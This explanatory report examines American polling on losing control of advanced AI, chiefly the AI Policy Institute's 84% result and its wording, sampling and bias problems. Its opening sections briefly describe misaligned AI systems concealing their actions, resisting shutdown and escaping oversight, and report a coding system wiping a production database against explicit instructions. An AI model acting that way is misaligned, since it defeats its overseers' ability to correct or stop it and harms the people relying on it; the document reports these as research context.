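# American public opinion on losing control of powerful AI and on whether Congress should act

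## What losing control of AI means and how polls measure opinion on it

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Pollsters have asked Americans about it regularly since 2023, and most often in 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84% of likely voters surveyed that June agreed that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it. Interpreting such a figure requires some knowledge of what experts mean by loss of control and how pollsters find respondents.

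### Loss of control and its neighbours

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reserves the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". A system would need the ability to undermine oversight (for instance by concealing what it does, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to stop it), a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to computers, money or infrastructure to have the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment, meaning that training has left the system with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might resist shutdown because it could not pursue its goals once it was off.

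Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions arguably meets that definition, but it fails the stricter one because people regained control easily. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found no agreed one. They therefore propose three degrees: "deviation" for harm that is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophe.

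Definitions also differ on how control is lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both scenarios in which people passively cede control and ones in which AI systems actively undermine it, whereas Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind. Someone who tells a pollster that we could lose control of AI may mean anything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to the end of human government, and a one-sentence question has little room to specify which.

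The public's answers also can't be marked right or wrong, because experts disagree. Some think catastrophic loss of control is implausible, and others think it is likely enough to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier.

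Polls often don't separate loss of control from misuse, job losses and extinction. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, such as committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and the system does what that person wants. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, though the two can overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight. Question wording can also remove the distinction. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the June survey's full wording and overall results. One policy option in the survey would require developers to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control, so respondents who fear only one of these risks would still pick it.

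AI can cause job losses even when it works as its makers intended. A question on whether someone feels more excited or more concerned about AI will capture the fear of job losses along with every other fear. Some polls ask about these subjects separately. For example, a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about keeping AI under human control and protecting workers as separate priorities for government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

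Extinction is only one possible outcome of losing control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss could instead leave humanity marginalised or stuck in a dystopia. Of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature, four ended in extinction; the rest involved harms such as war, engineered pandemics and the disruption of critical infrastructure. Extinction could also happen without a loss of control, for example if a group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. A poll on extinction therefore counts some people who have never thought about control and misses some whose main worry is losing it.

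Superintelligence is AI that is better than humans at nearly everything. Pollsters word it differently. The AI Policy Institute, for example, wrote of systems "smarter than humans" without saying at what. Researchers disagree on whether loss of control requires superintelligence. Some definitions assume it, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell's, which Stix and colleagues quote, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Opinion on whether companies should build superintelligence is therefore about a type of system, and it can differ from opinion on loss of control, which is a type of failure.

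### Who answers the questions

The AP-NORC poll interviewed adults. The AI Policy Institute interviewed likely voters, the people a pollster expects to vote, usually because they say they will or have voted before. Registered voters are a group in between, made up of everyone on the electoral roll, whether or not they will vote. Polling a narrower group suits a question about pressure on Congress, but it leaves out many people whose lives AI will affect. Polls of different groups can also get different results even if no one has changed their mind.

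How a pollster finds these people matters at least as much. For a probability panel, researchers draw addresses at random from a near-complete list, such as the US Postal Service's, and invite the residents by mail to join and take occasional surveys, mostly online. The researchers know each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that a household will accept. The AP-NORC sample came from a probability panel, NORC's AmeriSpeak. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who join through advertisements or websites that pay for completed surveys. The AI Policy Institute got its respondents from opt-in panels through the supplier Cint Exchange. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) links the growth of opt-in polling to the rising cost of probability polling.

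The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the two methods. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, with about 5,000 adults in each, weighted all six in the same way and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the probability panels were off by 3.6 points and the opt-in samples by 11.2. However, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because politically engaged people are more willing to join, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of actual turnout. The benchmarks covered facts such as voting, health and work, so the study does not directly measure error on attitudes to AI.

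Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and tend to say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability panels. Such respondents inflate rare opinions far more than common ones. If 8% of a sample says yes to everything, a belief held by 2% of the honest respondents will appear at almost 10%, nearly five times its true size, while one held by 80% of them will appear at just under 82%. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* describes a case consistent with this pattern, in which an opt-in poll appeared to show that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust, but a Pew probability sample found very few who did. Even when a large majority agrees, a few points of any "agree" figure from an opt-in panel may come from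 bogus respondents.

Software can now supply bogus answers too. *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (Ulea, 2025) describes a Dartmouth study in which AI tools passed as human survey-takers. The share of such answers seems to vary by survey company. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably machine-written, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The Pew Research Center calculates that a cheat could in theory make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys with five automated accounts, but only $22 from Pew's own panel, which allows one account per person and sends each member fewer than two surveys a month.

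Opt-in samples reach many members of small groups cheaply, and *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a comparison of opt-in and probability samples, cites studies of pre-election polls in which opt-in samples did as well as probability samples or better. But election polls may make opt-in samples look more accurate than they are on other subjects. Pollsters can adjust an election sample by past vote, which is very close to what the poll measures, but they have no official count of attitudes to AI to use in the same way.

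That adjustment is called weighting. The pollster counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Its toplines show how large the adjustment can be. Of the 1,007 respondents, 823 (82%) got a follow-up question meant only for people who had voted in 2024, but voters make up 95% of the weighted sample. The other 184 respondents each count, on average, as about a quarter of a person.

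Weighting can correct a sample with too few graduates or too many women, but it cannot remove differences between volunteers and non-volunteers of the same age, sex, schooling and vote. If people who fill in surveys for rewards are more at ease with technology than similar people who don't, the weighted result will still overstate how at ease the public is. Pew weighted its six samples on 12 variables, including religion, partisanship and frequency of internet use, and the opt-in samples still had larger errors. Weighting also cannot make careless answers accurate. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which helps, but according to research cited by NORC, overly strict screening can also bias a result because it removes real people whose attention wandered.

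### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range within which that luck alone would usually move a result, normally at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n).

Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With n = 1,007, p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/1,007, or about 0.000248. Its square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 0.031, or ±3.1 points.

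The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points, compared with ±3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,007 people. The margin is wider because of weighting. When some respondents count for far more than others, the result depends heavily on fewer people and becomes less stable. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the implied design effect is (4.2/3.1)², or about 1.85 using the unrounded value of 3.1. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545, the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. The same calculation works for the AP-NORC poll.

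| Poll | Population and panel | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters, opt-in | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | about 545 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | Adults, probability | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | 1.9 | about 1,140 |

The design effects are almost equal, although one poll drew its panel at random and the other took volunteers. A margin of error doesn't reflect that difference, so many survey researchers object to printing one for an opt-in poll. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR guidance that calls the practice "misleading". AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) is a little more permissive, allowing a measure of precision for a non-probability sample if the pollster defines it and describes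 in detail the model behind it, including how the assumptions were validated. The ±4.2 is best read as the random sampling error one would expect if the weighted volunteers behaved like a random sample.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for the effects of question wording, earlier questions, who volunteered or refused, or inattentive answers. Election polls show how large the total error is, because they can be checked against the vote count. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and finds that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where chance alone would produce 5%. The real uncertainty was roughly double what the margins implied.

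Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" based on mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of any bias. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias, so it often does little to reduce the total error. A margin of ±4.2 corresponds to a standard error of 2.1 points. If the poll also had a bias of 5.8 points, a figure borrowed from Pew's average error for opt-in samples, its typical total error would be √(2.1² + 5.8²), or about 6.2 points. Quadrupling the number of respondents would reduce that only to 5.9.

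### Four things a question can measure

Much of the apparent disagreement between AI polls comes from questions that measure different things. Some measure concern, by asking how worried people are or whether they are more concerned than excited. Others measure judged likelihood, by asking how probable it is that people will lose control of AI, and by when. Bengio and colleagues describe experts who think the risk merits attention largely because the outcome would be so bad, and members of the public may likewise reasonably worry a lot about something they think will probably never happen.

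Policy preference is what people want done, such as introducing mandatory safety standards, the safeguards that the law would require developers to meet. It does not necessarily follow from fear of losing control. One person may support such standards because of scams or job losses, and another may fear runaway AI but distrust the government to regulate it. Preferences also depend on which alternative the question offers and whether it mentions a drawback.

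Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Polls on AI could measure it more directly. The AI Policy Institute asked whether AI will become a more or less important political issue than it is now. The answer is a prediction about politics in general, so a respondent can say "more important" and still vote based on grocery prices.

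## The June 2026 survey question on losing control and Congress

The AI Policy Institute, the organisation behind the 84% result, works to reduce the risk that its survey asked about. On its website, it calls itself an independent research organisation and lists polling as part of its mission. It also wants to change policy. Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, a fundraising page in the institute's own words, describes its mission as being to "channel public concern into effective governance" and names loss of control as a main focus. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) The institute briefs members of Congress, has its staff speak to journalists and presents its polling to senior policymakers in both parties. Its 2026 budget is $3.87 million, about a quarter of which pays for polling,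 research and events. Two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, brought in $1.635 million.

The institute's sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, does the lobbying. Daniel Colson founded and directs the institute and also leads the network, and several other senior staff work for both. Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying* asks donors to pay for lobbying on data-centre security and transparency requirements for AI developers. The network hopes to build bipartisan coalitions in the House and Senate to pass laws that prepare the country for AGI. A poll in which voters of both parties say they want Congress to act is useful to this effort.

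That interest doesn't make the number wrong. The institute published its full question wording and results by group, so outsiders can check much of its work. But a sponsor chooses what to ask and how to phrase it, and weighting can't correct for those choices.

The AI Policy Institute designed and ran the survey itself, interviewing 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It does not define "likely voter" in its methodology, and its published questionnaire omits the attention checks and the number of people who failed them.

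The survey's timing also matters a little, because federal oversight was in the news. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking AI developers to voluntarily submit their models for a security review. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA TODAY story about the survey, led with the 68% who preferred a formal government review of the most advanced models and left out the questions about control.

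### The three statements on control

Survey respondents could answer agree, disagree or not sure to each of three statements about control, but could not show how strongly they felt. The statement about Congress has two sentences. The first is that, as AI systems become more powerful, "there is a serious risk of losing control ...". The second is "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed".

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
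|---|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |

These figures come from the toplines, but the institute's report gives 9% unsure for the Congress statement. The first two rows each add up to 101% because of rounding. The survey's margin of error is ±4.2 points, which narrows to about ±3.1 points for the 84% result, a range of 81% to 87% from sampling error alone. Large majorities of both parties agreed with all three statements.

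The companion statements are simpler, and agreement with them shows less than it might appear to. Someone can want an off switch on a powerful machine as a routine precaution without believing it is likely to be needed. The off-switch statement also doesn't specify who would guarantee the switch or how it would work. The institute acknowledges this and describes several possible mechanisms, from controls on the specialised chips that AI needs to cutting the power at a data centre. The statement about smarter-than-human AI sets a condition for companies but doesn't mention a law, so a respondent might agree with it as a rule of good conduct and still not want Congress to enforce it. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had demonstrated control.

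The two companion results are good evidence that likely voters want people to stay in charge of AI. They provide little evidence of how serious voters think the risk is or what they think Congress should do. Only the statement about Congress covers those two points, and it combines them in one item.

### Two claims, one answer

Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in a president "to handle domestic and foreign policy". Someone who trusts the president on only one of these has no good answer, and nobody can tell what a given answer meant. Pew advises splitting it into two questions.

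How much the problem matters depends on how people read the statement. If they read it literally and agreed only if they accepted both sentences, then at least 84% of likely voters think the risk is serious and at least 84% want Congress to deal with it.

Now suppose instead that people agree if they accept either sentence. The share who agree is then

share holding the first claim + share holding the second − share holding both.

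If 60% of voters accept each claim and 36% accept both, then 24% accept only the claim about risk, 24% accept only the claim about Congress, and 16% accept neither. The poll would still show 84% agreement (60 + 60 − 36), although little more than a third of voters accept both claims.

That example assumes that the two beliefs are unrelated (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), which is unlikely because people who think the risk is serious have more reason to want Congress to act. If 90% of the people who believed each claim also believed the other, the same 84% would mean that about 76% believed each claim and 69% believed both. Some people probably read the statement literally and others agreed with its general drift, but the published results can't show how many did each.

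The question could also understate agreement with one of its two claims, which might exceed 84% if each were asked about separately. A voter may think the risk is serious but trust the states, the courts or the companies more than Congress. Another may think the risk is small but still want Congress to guard against it. If they read the question literally, neither can agree with it, so both would be among the roughly 17% who disagreed or weren't sure.

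The AI Policy Institute's summaries make the result look simpler than the question was. On its web page for the survey, the institute writes that 84% "say Congress should ensure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed". This wording omits the first sentence of the statement, so it presents agreement with the whole statement as a demand for action.

The statement doesn't specify what Congress should do. Congress could address the risk by holding hearings, paying for research, encouraging voluntary tests, passing mandatory safety standards or banning more powerful systems. Senators who favour voluntary tests and senators who want a ban could both cite the 84%. The same voters were divided on specific policies, with 65% preferring a required government review of advanced models and 22% preferring a voluntary one. The statement also doesn't specify who might lose control, which could be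 the company that built the system, the government or humanity as a whole.

Specific wording can draw more support than vague wording. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" for the other half, 52% chose it. A specific measure against loss of control could likewise be more popular than a general one, but the 84% doesn't show how many people would support any particular bill.

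### How much the agree/disagree format adds

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers have found this tendency, called acquiescence, in more than a hundred studies. Respondents who have never thought about a subject may treat "agree" as the easy answer, and others may defer to whoever wrote the statement. All three of the institute's statements about control favoured more of it, so anyone who agreed by habit raised the share agreeing with each one.

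Researchers can measure the effect by comparing an agree/disagree question with a forced choice. HuffPost's *Acquiescence Bias* describes three tests that University of Michigan researchers ran between 1974 and 1976. When respondents were asked whether they agreed that men were better suited than women to politics, 44% to 46% agreed. When they had to choose between men, women and both equally, only 33% to 38% chose men. The gap was somewhere between 6 and 13 points. Some of it may not have been acquiescence, since the forced choice also reminded people that they could answer "both equally".

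Another method is to reverse the statement. If people respond only to the content, the share who agree with a claim should equal the share who disagree with its opposite. Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, corrected an error in their own large test of this kind and stood by its main results. They had asked online samples in the United States and China 53 questions, randomly assigning each respondent the original or the reversed version. Apparent belief was higher with the original version on 52 of the 53. In the example closest to the institute's statement, 80% of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed that candidates need not accept it.

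Hill and Roberts propose averaging the results of the two versions, which removes acquiescence if it adds as much to one as it takes from the other. For the election question, that gives (80 + 52)/2, or 66%, and puts the effect of acquiescence at 14 points in each direction. The size of the effect varied widely. A question about whether the Chinese government made the coronavirus as a weapon showed almost none, while one about the FBI director's letter to Congress on Hillary Clinton's emails showed a gap of 42 points between versions. Many of the questions concerned rumours or obscure facts, on which people are especially likely to guess. Loss of control of AI is less obscure than some of these, but many voters may still not have had a settled view of it before the survey.

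It is less clear who is most prone to acquiescence. Pew reports the usual finding that less educated and less informed people agree more readily. Hill and Roberts initially found the same, but other researchers noticed that 14 people with missing data had an education score of −3105. Once this error was fixed, the data showed more acquiescence among the better educated. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reply to Hill and Roberts, traces one of their findings to inattentive and fraudulent respondents and concludes that attention checks alone do not fully solve the problem.

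The institute relied on attention checks, but many such checks miss most bogus respondents, according to Mercer (2026) in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. The paper reports a Pew test on 11,114 adults from opt-in sources, which included trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% claimed to use a social network that Pew had made up. In all, 18% failed at least one of four trap questions. Removing them cut the share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%.

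In a bad case, 18% of the institute's weighted sample would have agreed without reading the statement. Agreement among everyone else would then be (84 − 18)/(100 − 18), or about 80%. Bogus respondents could have added a few points but could not have created the majority. Acquiescence among genuine respondents could matter more, because attention checks aren't designed to catch people who read a statement, have no firm opinion and click "agree".

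The format does not guarantee a large majority either. In a British experiment, YouGov asked one group whether they agreed that the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could better control its borders. The statement gave a reason to leave and none to stay, yet 38% agreed and 41% disagreed. People with firm views resist one-sided statements, and very few of the institute's respondents rejected the one they were given.

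### The institute's case that the result is robust

The institute argues that support for oversight doesn't depend on how it asks the question. It asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, beating the alternative by at least five to two each time. It says its questionnaire has neutral ordering, balanced framing and "no advocacy-push items". It also cites a 2023 study for which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results closely matched.

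The eight versions are good evidence about oversight in general, but none measures whether voters consider the risk of losing control serious. In the only version that mentions human control, voters preferred mandatory safety standards, covering both human control and bioweapons, to no regulation by 78% to 8%. This is the institute's best evidence because respondents had to choose between two options rather than simply agree. It shows a strong preference for some rules over none, which is close to the claim about Congress, but it doesn't isolate loss of control as the reason.

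The institute's methodology also refers to split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample get different wordings so that readers can attribute a difference in results to the wording. But AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of the eight versions, so nearly everyone answered all of them. The whole sample also got a single version of each control statement. The 59% to 78% range therefore mixes the effects of different wordings and different policies, and people who had backed oversight once may have wanted to stay consistent.

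Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. In the published questionnaire, six questions about testing and reviewing AI models come before the control statements, and two of them mention cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Pew has found that question order can change answers considerably. In November 2008, 81% wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama if Pew had first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, compared with 66% if it had not. Any effect in the institute's survey could have gone either way, because the earlier questions also included objections to regulation, such as red tape and slower innovation.

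YouGov repeated the institute's questions in 2023 with identical wording. The repeat could show whether the institute's respondents were unusual, but it couldn't detect bias in the wording, which would have appeared in both surveys. It also came three years before the June 2026 statements.

Unlike most of the survey's policy questions, the control statements gave respondents no reason to disagree. Eight other questions gave an argument on each side before asking whether respondents supported or opposed a proposal. Support on those ranged from 55% to 71%, and opposition from 13% to 26%. On the control statements, 82% to 86% agreed and only 6% to 8% disagreed. The proposals were different, so the missing arguments can't explain the whole gap. Still, Pew has found that mentioning a single drawback can greatly reduce support for the same proposal. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military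 action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

A neutral test would split the statement into two questions. In one, respondents could say whether losing control of advanced AI is a serious risk or a danger that developers can manage as the technology improves. In the other, they could say whether Congress should set legal requirements to prevent a loss of control or leave the matter to companies and existing law, with the best short argument given for each side. The pollster would randomise the order of the options, offer "not sure", and give a random half of the sample the original statement for comparison.

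The same people would need to answer both new questions, because separate totals don't show how many people hold both views. If 70% chose the serious-risk side and 75% wanted Congress to act, the share holding both views could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Confirming the literal reading of the June result would require about 84% to choose both. With a sample and design effect like the institute's, each half of the sample would have a margin of about ±6 points. The test could detect a drop of about seven points or more from 84%, and a result above 56% would show that a majority held both views.

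Measured wording effects give some idea of how far agreement could fall if the question were worded differently. Agreement would have to fall by more than 34 points for the majority to disappear. A fall as large as the one in Pew's Iraq experiment would leave 59%, and a fall matching the gap between versions of the election question would leave 56%. Only a fall about as large as the 42-point gap on Clinton's emails would bring agreement below half.

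## How worried Americans are about losing control

The AI Policy Institute's 84% figure combines a belief about risk with a demand on Congress. In autumn 2026, several other pollsters asked Americans about the danger alone. At the time, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump was resisting one because he feared it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Many respondents had probably just heard warnings about AI escaping human control, so some of the worry in these polls may fade as news coverage declines.

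### The questions closest to loss of control

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. A week later, Reuters published a poll of registered voters that the research company Ipsos conducted over the six days ending 5 October. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 gives that poll's result on control in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), but it paraphrases the question in Chinese, so the English wording may have been a little different.

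Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), the firm defined superintelligent AI as AI that outdoes people at almost every task, such as science, strategy and persuasion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll the network published on 18 September.

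| Poll | Who answered | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, via 商傳媒 | Registered voters | Whether they worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried |
| Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos | Registered voters | How much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI if companies built it | 61% little or none |
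| CBS News | Americans | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |

All of these results would still be majorities after allowing for sampling error. If Bryson Gillette's poll had a design effect like the AI Policy Institute's, its 61% would have a margin of error of about ±4 points, putting the low end at about 57%.

The 62% and 61% figures are similar by coincidence. Reuters/Ipsos asked about worry, while Bryson Gillette asked for a prediction about a technology that companies may or may not build. Quinnipiac didn't mention control, so its 73% may include people who fear only misuse.

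### Concern is more common than expectation

People can understand "how concerned are you?" in two ways. Some will report how much the prospect troubles them given how unlikely they think it is. Others will report how bad the outcome would be, and almost everyone would consider the end of humanity very bad. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked only whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, which someone can accept while putting the chance at one in a hundred. Even so, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

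Firmer wording seems to produce less concern. In a YouGov survey from around March 2026, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 14% were very concerned, compared with 38% in Quinnipiac's poll. The difference is odd if the answers are taken literally, because YouGov's question covered all technologies, including AI, and still drew 32 points less concern overall. YouGov's "will cause the end" is a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten", and naming AI may bring more vivid dangers to mind than the word "technology" does. But six months of alarming news separated the two polls, and the pollsters recruited respondents differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the wording.

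The share falls again when pollsters ask what people expect to happen. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Compared with the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned, this suggests that well over half of concerned people don't think extinction is likely. The comparison is rough because The Argument polled registered voters in early summer, while Quinnipiac polled adults in September.

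An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos is the best designed of the polls that covered extinction, because it used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a probability panel. Respondents rated several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and 33% called human extinction a "high risk" (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Some of them probably don't expect extinction but use the phrase as engineers do when they call a one-in-fifty chance of a bridge collapsing a high risk.

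News coverage often blurs these degrees. Three articles from mid-September, apparently about the same Politico poll, describe its result in quite different terms. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives about the same figure but uses the word "fear" in its headline. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) goes further, though someone who rates a risk as moderate is probably not terrified.

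If the Politico figure includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, the polls are fairly consistent. Roughly a third of Americans give a strong answer about AI and human survival, whether the option is "high risk" (33%) or "very concerned" (38%). About two-thirds to three-quarters give either a strong answer or a milder one. The share who think extinction is likely (27%) is close to the share who give a strong answer, although no poll has shown that they are the same people.

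The lower figures are also less reliable, because respondents who say yes to everything inflate rare opinions most. If 8% of The Argument's respondents did this, excluding them would lower the share who thought extinction likely from 27% to about 21%, or (27 − 8)/(100 − 8).

All of these questions use words instead of numbers, and as reported, none sets a deadline. A voter who expects AI to destroy humanity by 2040 and another who expects it in some distant century would both answer "likely". Asking for the chance, out of 100, that people will lose control of AI by a given year would distinguish the two. But some people say 50 when they mean they have no idea, so the pollster would also need to offer "not sure".

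Few of the voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity treat it as a top issue. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues, while about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. So only around 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority (rounding makes this figure imprecise), hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives. Many may also have never considered the question before and picked an answer that sounded reasonable. A serious accident could turn a theoretical belief into a strong one, whereas a guess could go either way in the next poll.

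### Fear for survival and doubts about control

Bryson Gillette's question comes closer than the others to loss of control as researchers use the term, because it was directly about how much control humans would have. But it was conditional on companies building superintelligent AI. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that companies will ever build it, and an 80% chance that humans would then keep little or no control. She belongs to the 61%, but she thinks the chance of losing control in this way is only 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Another voter may think superintelligence is impossible and still answer that nobody could control it.

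The definition probably affected the answers too. It told voters that superintelligent AI would surpass humans at strategy and persuasion. Those skills would help a system escape oversight, so the definition gave voters a reason to doubt that humans could control it. The definition is still fair, because researchers who worry about superintelligence have such abilities in mind. It also gave respondents a shared idea of what they were being asked about, whereas Quinnipiac's "future AI systems" could mean next year's chatbot or a machine from science fiction.

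"Little or no control" also covers a wide range of situations. Many people would say parents have little control over what teenagers see online, without thinking the situation is permanent or catastrophic. Under Apollo Research's proposed strict definition, loss of control is both permanent and catastrophic. Some of the 61% surely had something that bad in mind, but the question gave them no way to say so.

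The October Reuters/Ipsos question has a different problem, because it combined two events: AI getting out of control and humanity's future being endangered as a result. A respondent who expects the first but thinks people would recover from it has no obvious answer. The result therefore measures fear that losing control would lead to catastrophe more than it measures doubts about control itself.

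An older question from the same pollsters did not mention a catastrophe. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 67% of Americans said that AI will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control. Slightly more people accepted this statement than the later one, although it is stronger in one respect, saying "will" instead of "could". A likely reason is that it concerns AI's consequences and not the systems themselves. Someone who thinks that no one will be able to stop AI from flooding the internet with fake videos can accept the statement and still believe that every AI system will do exactly what its user tells it to. The question also asked about two things at once, because consequences can be unpredictable without being uncontrollable.

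ABC asked about "people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI", which resembles the passive loss of control in the Singapore Consensus. In the poll, 62% called it a high risk, 29 points more than said so of extinction. Americans find it much easier to believe that AI will weaken human judgment than that it will kill everyone. Some respondents may have been thinking of something more ordinary, such as students who can't write an essay without help. Still, the gap is better evidence than any comparison between polls, because ABC asked the same probability sample both questions on the same scale.

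More Americans say control is important than express worry on any of these measures. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. As with the off-switch statement, some may want this only as a precaution. But respondents didn't rate every goal this highly. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half did so for promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

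Another figure is easy to confuse with Quinnipiac's because the two happen to match. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies were doing too little to keep the technology from seriously harming society, based on a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. Serious harm to society could be anything from mass unemployment to extinction, and the question was about whether companies are careful enough. It therefore measures distrust of the companies at least as much as fear of AI. Quinnipiac found such distrust in the same month, when 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

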